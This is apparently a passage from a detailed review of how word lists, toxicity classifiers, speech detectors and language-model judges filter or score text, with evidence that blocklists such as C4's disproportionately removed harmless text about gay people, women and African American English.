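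Annotators can disagree about whether a sentence is toxic without any of them making a mistake. If two of three annotators consider a sentence toxic, a majority vote counts it as toxic, while a rule requiring unanimity counts it as harmless. Researchers can also count it as two-thirds of a toxic sentence. The resulting rate is the average share of readers who would call a text toxic, which is close to what Wu and Resnick wanted to estimate: how toxic the general public would find online comments. Researchers can compare the groups under all three rules. If the groups' ranking changes from one rule to another, it depends on whose judgment defines toxicity, which researchers can't settle by correcting the word list's errors.

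## What list-based filtering has done to text about and by particular groups

When developers filter training data with a word list, false alarms remove harmless text that the model then never learns from. If false alarms are more common for one group, the training data loses more of the harmless text about that group or by its members. When researchers use the same list in an evaluation, false alarms distort a percentage, which they can correct later.

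### The one-word rule in C4

The best-studied example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built in 2019 from one snapshot of Common Crawl to train the language model T5. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) explains that much of the scraped text, such as offensive language, placeholder text and source code, was unlikely to help with the tasks the researchers had in mind. One of their cleaning rules used LDNOOBW, the list Shutterstock uses for search suggestions. The rule removed every page that contained even one word on the list, whatever the word meant on that page.

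Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published C4 with and without the blocklist filter, so anyone can see what it removed. The figures for removed pages and the averages below are calculated from their totals.

| | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 500 |
| Removed by the blocklist | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |
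| Kept in C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 430 |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If harmless matches occur at random once every 10,000 words, the blocklist deletes about 4% of harmless 400-word pages and 13% of harmless 1,400-word pages. One group can therefore lose a larger share of its pages than another just because its pages are longer.

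The rule also affected T5's vocabulary. The developers built the English part from the filtered pages, so it has no entry for "sex", and the model splits the word into "s" and "ex".

### Pages that mention sexual orientation

To find out what the blocklist had removed, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and used software to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, since some clusters consisted of hate speech and a page about politics can also be abusive.

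They then searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "female". For each, they calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between the mention and removal:

PMI = log(removal rate of pages with the mention ÷ removal rate of all pages).

A PMI of zero means that pages with a given mention were removed at the average rate. With natural logarithms and an average of 7.6%, a PMI of 1 would mean a removal rate of about 21%. Mentions of sexual orientation had the highest PMI values, well above mentions of race and ethnicity.

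"Heterosexual" was also among the most affected terms, which suggests that the subject of sex, rather than hostility toward gay people, explains part of the result. The lower values for race may be misleading, because the search pattern for Black people also counts pages that mention a black car or black shoes. If the list removes those pages at the average rate, they pull the PMI toward zero and hide some of the effect on pages about Black people.

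Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of deleted pages, apparently 50 mentioning "lesbian" and 50 mentioning "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. At that sample size, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 13–35% and 24–50%.

Most of the deleted pages with these words were sexual or offensive, probably because pornography sites use "lesbian" and "gay" as category labels. The audit doesn't say what share of all pages mentioning "gay" the blocklist removed, but suppose it was 20%. If 36% of those were harmless, and all the kept pages were too, the list would have deleted about 8% of the harmless pages mentioning "gay". The equivalent figure for all pages is about 5%, counting every deleted page outside the sexual clusters as harmless. The gap between pages mentioning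 "gay" and all pages would then be 12 points in overall removal rates, but only about three points among harmless pages.

A real difference in content could therefore explain most of the gap, but the list would still delete harmless pages about gay people more often than other harmless pages. The audit can't show the exact proportions because nobody read a sample of the pages the blocklist kept.

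### Mentions of women and men

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions, by name, of people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these mentions by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

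| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list (LDNOOBW) | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List derived from Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
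| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

In one study, word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men when the two groups of each gender were combined, although the difference was tiny for Perspective. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who ran the study, conclude that this always happens, but the Hatebase list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

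Profanity-check had a larger relative gap between women and men than the word lists did. It removed mentions of women almost four times as often as mentions of men, compared with 1.8 times for the Shutterstock list. The last two filters in the table, which keep pages that resemble a reference collection, removed mentions of men more often. However, they are poor substitutes for a toxicity filter, because the OpenWebText version removed 45% of the sentences but kept 69% of those that the lists and classifiers had flagged.

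A large ratio can have a small effect on the whole corpus. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering with the Shutterstock list and 21.2% after. The imbalance exists mainly because people on the web write much more about famous men than about famous women. C4's rule might have had a larger effect, since it deletes the whole page, while this experiment removed only the matching sentence.

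The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the experiment mentions a named person, so some of the matches for "dick" are probably men called Dick. If so, these false matches raised the rate for men, and the gap in sexual content between sentences about women and men is larger than the table shows. The top matches for the Hatebase list also included terms with ordinary uses, such as "slave", which is common in writing about history, and "married to", which is common in biographies.

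To see whether topics differed, Stranisci and Hardmeier checked the occupations of the people in sentences flagged by the lists or toxicity classifiers. For men, the most common occupations were much the same as in the unfiltered data. For Western women, the most common was "pornographic actor", which wasn't in their top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five.

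Pornography therefore explains some of the gap for Western women. Repeating the comparison without pornographic performers would show how much, but the study doesn't report that calculation or any human labels for the flagged sentences. It also covers only people famous enough for Wikidata, so it can't show what filters do to text about women in general.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

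The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues covers more groups, including transgender people and 17 world regions. Besides the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, it tests two classifiers, called DOLMA and HateBERT in the audit, and three *guardrails*, which are models that screen a chatbot's input and output. These are some of the flag rates for the four filters:

| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America | Western Europe |
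|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% | 46.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| DOLMA | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 29.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The audit calculated its removal rates only among sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged, so they aren't removal rates for ordinary web text. In the 2025 experiment, the Shutterstock list removed 2–4% of mentions, not half.

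Analyzing only flagged sentences can create a difference between groups. Suppose a sexual word list flags 100 of 10,000 sentences, or 1%, about each of two groups, A and B. Other filters flag another 100 sentences about A but only 25 about B. Among flagged sentences, the list then accounts for 50% of those about A (100 of 200) and 80% of those about B (100 of 125), which looks like a strong bias against B.

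If every sentence had at least one flag, the four published rates in each column would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77% for cisgender people and 77% for men. The calculation must have included some sentences without a flag, perhaps because the classifiers' thresholds changed between steps. Until the denominators are clear, the safest reading is that sexual vocabulary makes up more of what these filters find in sentences about transgender people and women. The table can't show how much more of the text about these groups a filter would delete.

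The result for Central America needs particular caution. Sexual terms appear in 99.3% of the group's sentences, and a likely explanation is that many of those sentences come from a few pornography or advertising pages that repeat the same text. All 17 regions together had only 9,975 sentences, and the confidence intervals treat each one as independent. Resampling whole documents, as the researchers did when they measured how often the systems agreed, would show whether the result depends on a handful of sites.

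All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. Stranisci and colleagues regard this as evidence that different systems erase the same groups. But the guardrails agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with the other filters, so they may be flagging the same sexual content as that list. Agreement between the systems therefore doesn't show whether they share a bias or the sentences about these groups differ in topic.

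People can, at least in principle, weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of deleting it. Two linguistics students did this for 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. One was a review that praised two characters, "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen".

That figure shows the filters delete a lot of text that people would keep, but it doesn't estimate the filters' precision on the web, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed and a reader may keep a sentence despite considering it toxic. The audit also doesn't break the judgments down by group. If the students would have kept 90% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 85% of those about cisgender people, most of the flags would be questionable for both groups, and the list's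 ambiguity would explain little of the difference between the groups.

### Text by African American writers

The studies so far concern the people a text mentions. Measuring what a filter does to text *by* a group is harder, because most web pages don't identify their authors' race, gender or sexuality.

Dodge and colleagues considered it both infeasible and ethically questionable to guess authors' identities, so they estimated the dialect of each page instead. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets, which had learned which words are common in areas with different racial and ethnic populations according to the US census. They assigned each page to its most likely category and calculated how many pages the blocklist removed:

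| Inferred dialect | Removed by the C4 blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Part of the difference may come from reclaimed slurs. According to research that Dodge and colleagues cite, people find a variant of the n-word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. The blocklist includes that variant, so C4's rule deletes any page that contains it, whoever used it.

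The rates also depend on the dialect model. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to C4 and found 447,032 African American English documents before blocklist filtering and 280,604 after it, a loss of 37%. Three native speakers then read 1,054 of the texts the model had assigned to this dialect.

| Probability according to the model | Texts with features of the dialect, according to native speakers |
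|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The model classified fewer than half of the texts in each row correctly, and it did worst when it was most confident. Deas and colleagues suggest that it reacts to superficial signals such as abbreviations and the names of artists like Lil Wayne. The table covers about 60,000 documents in C4. It leaves out most of the documents that the model assigned to the dialect, which had a probability below 50%.

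Because so many labels are wrong, the removal rate for real African American English could be much higher or lower than 42%. If 40% of the labeled pages are genuine, the overall rate would be about 42% whether the list removed 90% of the genuine pages and 10% of the mislabeled ones, or 10% of the genuine pages and 63% of the mislabeled ones.

The errors probably aren't random either. If swearing or a variant of the n-slur makes the model more likely to label a page as African American English, the same word can both put the page in the group and get it deleted. A high removal rate would then partly reflect how the researchers defined the group.

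Song lyrics could explain the high removal rate, so Deas and colleagues searched the documents for word sequences from hip hop songs. They found matches in nearly 15% of the documents before the blocklist was applied and 12% afterward. If the set they searched also shrank by 37%, the blocklist removed about half of the documents with lyrics and 35% of the others. Lyrics therefore explain only a small part of the removal rate, although the collection of lyrics was incomplete.

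Grammatical features offer a way to check, independently of the listed words, whether a blocklist removes African American English. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, asked whether grammar or word choice makes hate speech classifiers treat the dialect unfairly. A blocklist matches only words, so if grammatical features become rarer after filtering, the listed words tend to occur in the same documents as those features. Deas and colleagues found that all the grammatical features they measured became rarer after the blocklist was applied. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less common afterward. This is better evidence that the blocklist removed real African American English, though long documents are more likely to contain both a given feature and a listed word.

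Even when a dialect is correctly identified, the text may not be by a native speaker. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American English were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The model also mistook Hawaiian Creole for African American English.

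Other studies avoid inferring dialect from the text. *AboutMe* (2024) examines filters using pages where website authors describe themselves, which is more direct but leaves out everyone without such a page. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) analyzed tweets, YouTube reviews and recorded interviews with African American speakers. They counted expressions from a dictionary of African American English in each text and controlled for grammar and other features of the vocabulary. They also compared texts with similar meanings to separate the effect of dialect from that of topic.

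In several cases, texts by African American speakers still received higher toxicity or more negative sentiment scores than similar texts by others, though the differences were smaller in the interviews than online. For example, Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24. Neither sentence contains an insult, and a toxicity word list wouldn't flag either one. These results support the claim that automated tools penalize the dialect itself, but they come mainly from classifiers and can't be used to estimate C4's removal rates.

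### The case for filtering and the replies

Some of the evidence against C4's blocklist also shows why developers wanted one. In the study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers considered 48.1% of texts in the dialect inappropriate for a language model to generate before filtering, and 28.9% after it. The share they thought reinforced stereotypes fell from 40.7% to 24.5%.

If these percentages held for all the documents labeled as African American English, about 80% of those deleted would have been inappropriate. This estimate is rough because the researchers favored texts with high probabilities, and the speakers rated only those that seemed human-written and contained the dialect. The speakers barely agreed with each other about appropriateness (0.19, where 0 is chance) and agreed no more than chance about stereotypes (−0.02).

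More text about a group doesn't necessarily help that group. The students in the 2026 audit wanted to remove 41 sentences for presenting sex workers as commodities and 32 for objectifying people by race. A model trained on such pages could learn to associate those groups with pornography. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering toxic training data made models less likely to produce unsafe text.

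Opponents reply that deleting a text for one listed word is a bad way to get these benefits. Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists because they delete medical and legal texts and debates about same-sex marriage but keep hostile texts that contain no listed word. The blocklist also missed many texts that native speakers considered inappropriate, and many of these contained listed words that were respelled or written with asterisks, such as "fuk".

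Another reply is that filtering makes models worse. Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on filtered data will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, although they didn't train models in their audit to test this. The earlier work that found filtered models produced less unsafe output also found that they scored lower on standard benchmarks. Stranisci and Hardmeier add that the filtered models were worse at recognizing toxic text.

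The students wanted to keep 22 sentences because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. One was an advertisement similar to those they wanted to remove as degrading. Better software can't settle the whole dispute, because developers have to decide which harm matters more before they can say whether a flag is a mistake.

Removing the blocklist would also do little to make African American English common in training data. According to Deas and colleagues, the dialect makes up 0.08% of C4's documents with the blocklist and 0.11% without it, although about 10% of Americans speak it. Its share is only 0.18% even in RedPajama-v2, which is filtered relatively little. These estimates come from the same unreliable dialect model, but they suggest that the choice of sources affects the dialect's share more than the blocklist does.

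### Which recent corpora still use word lists

Some developers still delete a document because of a single word. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose word list includes *zak*, which can be an insult but usually means "bag" or "pocket". The developer accepted such losses because the model had already learned from other text and needed only a high-quality supplement. Later versions were planned to include other measures, such as a classifier. The German and English phone model described earlier also kept a word list, but its 0.5% threshold keeps long documents with an isolated match.

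Other projects no longer use a word list as the deciding filter. *RedPajama* (2024) supplies quality measurements with its web text, so users can choose their own filters. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb, a large web corpus, excludes adult sites by address and then applies C4's text-quality rules, except the punctuation rule. A list of addresses can remove a pornography site without deleting a news article about pornography. The description doesn't make clear whether the rules FineWeb applies include C4's word list.

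The Common Pile and Apertus use toxicity classifiers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the Apertus developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Removing a fixed share prevents a badly calibrated classifier from deleting half the documents in one language, but it treats toxicity as equally common in all of them. If 1% of the documents in one language and 10% in another are toxic, the filter has to delete many harmless documents in the first and leave many toxic ones in the second.

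A new corpus can be affected by the list even if its creators don't use it. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a toxicity classifier, but it also includes text from C4, which was already filtered with the 2019 blocklist.

For many models, outsiders can't tell which filters the developers used. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight approaches to reducing harm in training data, from word lists to unspecified "safety policies". The reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any. Newer reports tended to disclose less than older ones. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a filter list also publish how often it flags text about different groups. Publishing the deleted text as well, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, would let others check how many of those flags were wrong.

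## Whether classifiers and language models solve the problem

Many developers have moved from word lists to classifiers, and more recently to language models that judge each text against a written definition. These tools often catch more abuse than a list does. But a fair comparison between groups requires a tool's errors to be about equally common for each group, which higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee.

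### What a list offers and what it cannot detect

MuTox, a classifier for speech and text, was built to do better than the Toxicity-200 lists, but its developers credit the lists with covering about 200 languages and being "highly transparent". Anyone can trace a flag to the entry that caused it, read the flagged sentence and delete the entry if it is wrong. A list also needs no labeled examples, which are scarce or missing in most languages. Someone who keeps a copy of the list and the matching software can repeat a measurement years later and get the same result.

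Word lists ignore context and miss toxicity that uses no toxic word. *MuTox* gives the example of the threat "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". Adding any of these words to a list would flag huge amounts of harmless text. A classifier can learn from labeled examples that the combination is threatening, and one that works directly on speech might also pick up an aggressive tone.

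In the MuTox tests, the lists caught more than 80% of profanities but did much worse on hate speech and on threats or bullying, while the sensitivity of two classifiers barely varied between these categories. If people abuse one group mostly with swear words and another mostly with threats, a list will miss more of the abuse aimed at the second group. A classifier that is equally sensitive to both kinds of abuse will give a fairer comparison.

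### The list and the detector on the same speech

MuTox uses an encoder called SONAR to turn a written or spoken sentence into numbers that represent its meaning in much the same way in every language. A small neural network then uses those numbers to estimate how likely the sentence is to be toxic. Developers can therefore train the network on English and Spanish and apply it to languages that have no labeled data. This weakens one of the main arguments for word lists, but the results are uneven. In *Seamless*, a version trained this way caught 80% of toxic utterances in German but only 3% in Bengali. Detecting the failure in Bengali required labeled Bengali speech.

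The *Seamless* report from November 2023 also compares the word lists with a version of MuTox trained on labeled data in all the languages tested. Any detector can catch more toxicity by flagging more text, so the developers compared sensitivity at the same precision. For each language, they set MuTox's threshold so that its precision equaled the list's, or 30% if the list's precision was below 30%. The table shows some of the results.

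| | List: precision | List: sensitivity | MuTox: precision | MuTox: sensitivity on transcripts | MuTox: sensitivity on speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 31% | 40% | 49% | 18% |
| German | 43% | 37% | 43% | 90% | 91% |
| Italian | 18% | 32% | 30% | 33% | 12% |
| Arabic | 18% | 3% | 30% | 64% | 58% |
| Hindi | 9% | 1% | 30% | 86% | 77% |
| Mandarin | 0% | 0% | 30% | 13% | 32% |

In Italian, Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin, MuTox had to meet a stricter standard than the word list, so the table understates its advantage. But when MuTox worked directly on speech, it did worse than the list in English and Italian.

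The published averages are 55% for MuTox on transcripts and 19% for the lists, but they cover different sets of languages. MuTox has no figure for Korean, Swahili, Tagalog or Thai, probably because it could not reach 30% precision in them. In the 15 languages with figures for both, the lists average 23%, still well below MuTox.

The test data may favor both tools. According to *MuTox*, the developers used a word list and another classifier to choose many of the clips in 28 of the 30 languages, so clips with listed words are over-represented. They also referred annotators to the Toxicity-200 lists for help deciding which words were toxic. They trained the MuTox classifier on clips they had selected and labeled in the same way as the test clips.

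### Equal precision does not make languages comparable

Matching precision is a good way to compare two tools in one language, but it doesn't make a tool's rates comparable between languages. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision gives

detected rate = sensitivity × true rate ÷ precision.

Applying this to the figures in *Seamless* shows what each tool would have reported about the test clips:

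| | English | German | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in the test clips | 17% | 32% | 10% |
| Detected rate, list | 13% | 28% | 2% |
| Detected rate, MuTox on transcripts | 20% | 67% | 20% |

German clips were toxic 1.9 times as often as English ones. The word list would put the ratio at 2.1 and MuTox at 3.3, so the list gives the more accurate comparison here even though it is less sensitive. Arabic clips were toxic a little over half as often as English ones, but the list makes Arabic look almost free of toxicity, and MuTox makes it look as toxic as English.

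MuTox is so far off in German because its threshold there was set very low to match the word list's 43% precision. It therefore flagged about 57% of the harmless clips in German, compared with 15% in English. Nobody would choose such a low threshold for real use. A better one could make the error rates more similar, but finding it requires labeled clips in each language.

### When the scorer changes the ranking

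The choice of scorer can also change which translation system looks better. *Seamless* used both the lists and MuTox to measure the toxicity that three systems added when translating English speech into text in other languages. One of the systems used MinTox, described earlier, which makes a system avoid any listed word it has added.

| | General sentences, list | General sentences, MuTox | Templates, list | Templates, MuTox |
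|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T-Large | 0.31% | 0.31% | 0.23% | 3.12% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.10% | 2.84% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 with MinTox | 0.08% | 0.39% | 0.02% | 2.81% |

On general sentences, the system with MinTox is the best of the three when toxicity is measured with the word lists, but SeamlessM4T-Large is the best when it is measured with MuTox. MinTox brings a large improvement on the lists and almost none on MuTox. The lists were bound to show a large improvement because MinTox removes words that appear on them.

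Many of MuTox's flags may be false alarms that MinTox could not have removed. On templates, the lists flagged so little toxicity that removing all of it would hardly have changed the MuTox rate. The list averages also cover more languages than the MuTox averages. Still, a developer who reported only the list results would claim a reduction of nearly 80% on general sentences, which a second scorer does not confirm.

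In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) used both word lists and MuTox to compare groups. They translated the parts of HolisticBias sentences separately into seven languages and combined them into about six million sentences. They tested a translation system from *No Language Left Behind* in both directions. Added toxicity reached 1.7% when measured with the lists and 2.3% with MuTox.

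The study improves on the 2022 design by also scoring a human translation of each sentence. The list method flags a translation only if it contains more listed words than both the source and the human translation. If the ordinary word for "black" is on a language's list, both translations contain it, so the word doesn't trigger a flag. This removes many of the false alarms that made the 2022 ranking hard to interpret.

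Sentences about ability had the most added toxicity when translated from English, and sentences about body type had the most when translated into English. In 2022, sexual orientation ranked well above ability. The newer study covers fewer languages, uses different sentences and includes human translations, so the change in ranking doesn't show that translation systems now handle sentences about gay people better.

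The two scorers seem to rank the same axis first, since Tan and colleagues name one leading axis for each direction rather than one for each scorer. They don't calculate how closely the rest of the rankings match. The MuTox results also depend on the thresholds chosen. A system's translation counted as toxic only if it scored above 0.9, while the cutoff for the source and the human translation was 0.5. If the scores for one axis tend to fall between 0.5 and 0.9, a different cutoff could move that axis up the ranking.

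The Scandinavian HONEST study by Touileb and Nozza gives clearer evidence that the scorer can change which group appears to attract more toxicity. Switching from the word list to Perspective reversed the difference between men and women in four of the nine models. *MuTox* also reports a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 between the list's results and MuTox's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two tools often flag different sentences, so they can agree on an overall rate by coincidence.

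### How classifiers learn to flag group names

A word list that doesn't contain "gay" will never flag the sentence "I am a gay man". A classifier might, because it learns which words help to predict a toxic label. If most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity, much as if it were on a word list.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They tested the classifiers with artificial sentences containing identity terms and traced the errors to imbalances in the training data.

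Developers can correct some of these errors. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) tested two methods. One replaces all identity terms with the same placeholder, and the other penalizes the classifier during training when swapping one identity term for another changes its score. Both reduced the effect of identity terms on the score without making the classifier less accurate, but they had mixed effects on differences in error rates between groups. Swapping terms can also change whether a sentence is toxic, since it can repeat a stereotype about one group but not about another.

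Classifiers that learn from real social media posts have the same weakness. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) audited a model that Twitter used to avoid recommending abusive tweets. They looked for words that predicted its false alarms, as judged against human labels. The 350 strongest predictors included slurs that people often reclaim, words such as "racist" that people use to object to abuse, and the identity words "gay", "muslim", "trans" and "deaf". They also included "white", "american" and "male", so the problem was not limited to minorities.

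Yee and colleagues then retrained the model with about 44,000 more labeled tweets, 36,000 harmless and 8,000 abusive, which reduced the differences between terms with little loss of accuracy. Correcting a word list is often easier because it only requires deleting a line. Their method of finding words that predict false alarms also works for lists, and nobody has to guess which groups are affected.

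Classifiers can disagree with each other as much as lists do. In *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection*, Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 46 terms with 22 templates to make 16,008 lines of video game chat, such as "you play like a [person]". ToxBuster, a classifier from the game company Ubisoft, labeled 88% of them toxic, and Perspective labeled 14% toxic. Four Ubisoft employees labeled 1,363 of the lines, and a statistical model used their labels to estimate the rest, giving a toxic share of 51%.

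For many of the terms, ToxBuster caught more than 90% of the toxic lines, but only about half of its flags were right. It was more sensitive to terms such as "muslim", "mexican" and "trans" than Perspective or the human labels were. Perspective's low rate depends partly on the researchers' cutoff of 0.5. Compared with the human estimate, ToxBuster would greatly overstate how toxic these templates are, and Perspective would greatly understate it.

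HateCheck (2021) is a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors that separates several kinds of error that an overall accuracy score combines. Its many tests include some for harmless homonyms of slurs and some for reclaimed slurs. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite it as part of the evidence that Perspective flags reclaimed slurs too often. Such tests help diagnose errors, but they can't show how common an error is in real text, and a short sentence rarely shows who wrote it.

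A classifier's errors can also change the models that developers train with it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested several ways of making language models less toxic, such as further training on non-toxic text. The methods reduced toxicity but made the models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities, and stronger detoxification caused more damage. Xu and colleagues blame misleading correlations in the toxicity datasets. The models they tested are old, but a developer who relies on a biased classifier today could cause the same harm.

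### What speech adds

Tone of voice may help a system distinguish a joke from an insult. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues tested this in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024). They relabeled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox data and noted whether each mentioned a gender, religion, race or other group. They compared four detectors: the word list, the text classifier Detoxify, MuTox with transcripts only, and MuTox with both transcripts and recordings.

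The word list and MuTox with transcripts had high false positive rates, which rose further when a clip mentioned a group. Detoxify and MuTox with recordings had low rates, which fell for these clips. Correcting the transcripts, 21% of which contained errors, barely affected false positives in clips that mentioned groups. In these two languages, the bias therefore came mainly from the detectors rather than the transcription.

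The results don't show that using recordings solves the problem. Of the four detectors, MuTox with recordings had the worst overall balance of precision and sensitivity, and a detector that flags fewer clips will usually raise fewer false alarms. Even with recordings, it wrongly flagged clips that mention Black people more often than clips that mention no group, and clips that mention white people more often still. Some of these groups probably appear in few clips, and Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests because they consider the study exploratory.

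The labeling also took more work than usual. All three annotators for a language initially agreed on 66% of the clips. After discussion, they could not settle on a label for 48 clips, either because they disagreed or because they agreed that the clip was too ambiguous. In one, the speaker uses a variant of the n-word, and the annotators had been told not to guess who was speaking. Detoxify and MuTox with recordings flagged none of the 48. Bell and colleagues count that as a success, but some of these speakers may have meant to be abusive.

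### Language models as judges

A language model can classify text as toxic without special training. A researcher gives the model a definition and a text, and asks whether the text fits the definition. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma work in a similar way, with a written policy that the user can change. The same model can therefore be used to detect profanity in one study and hate speech in another. Unlike a word list, it can also take into account earlier messages in a conversation, or information about who wrote the text and whom it addresses, if the researcher supplies them.

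Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they point out that whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as toxic. Small changes to a prompt can affect the result, as Chance and Chang found with reclaimed slurs, and few researchers carefully track versions.

Bell and colleagues advise against labeling toxicity without people, because most of their clips were at least somewhat ambiguous and many needed long discussions. They base this advice on their experience as annotators, not on a test of language models.

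The much stronger models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than the ones Chance and Chang tested, but even a few mistakes can distort a comparison. As with word lists, when toxicity is rare, a difference of one percentage point in false positive rates creates a false gap of about the same size, even if the judge is at least 98% accurate for both groups. Baumann and colleagues showed that errors in models' labels can also lead to wrong conclusions in real data.

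A language model may also miss the same things as the system it evaluates, especially if both come from the same developer or learned from data cleaned by the same filter. Hartmann and colleagues describe this problem with Perspective, which developers used to filter training data and label examples for other classifiers, and then used again to evaluate the results. A model that had learned Perspective's errors could score well because the test contained the same errors. Human labels are the best protection, since a second automated judge may have learned from similar data.

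### When the scorer changes or closes

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a separate toxicity tool. The company stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and won't help existing users move to another service.

The closure affects a lot of research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 50 that used it to measure toxicity in online discussions. Unless someone saved the scores, nobody will be able to check those results by rescoring the texts. That includes some of the comparisons described earlier, such as the Scandinavian HONEST results.

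Perspective's scores were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting researchers choose a fixed version. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed.

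A researcher who had scored each year's comments as they appeared could therefore have reported a large fall in toxicity when only the model had changed. The same update could distort a comparison between groups if it removed more false alarms for one group than for another. Researchers should score all the texts in a comparison with the same version of the model, ideally on the same day.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation didn't mention. Abuse after that point would therefore not affect the score, whereas a word list applied to the whole text is more likely to flag longer comments. If one group writes longer comments, the two methods can err in opposite directions when used to compare authors.

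None of the obvious replacements solves all these problems. Detoxify is open and its users can keep a fixed copy, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages. According to its documentation, it also tends to rate profanity as toxic regardless of the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing the name researchers use for it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions, and human labels where possible. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should also publish its settings and the full prompt.

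They have also published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare a new scorer with the old one. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, some of which may no longer be available. Researchers who want to continue a series of measurements should score the same sample with both tools and have people label it. If the new tool gives a lower rate on the same texts, that difference should not be counted as a change in behavior.

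### Combining a list, a judge and human labels

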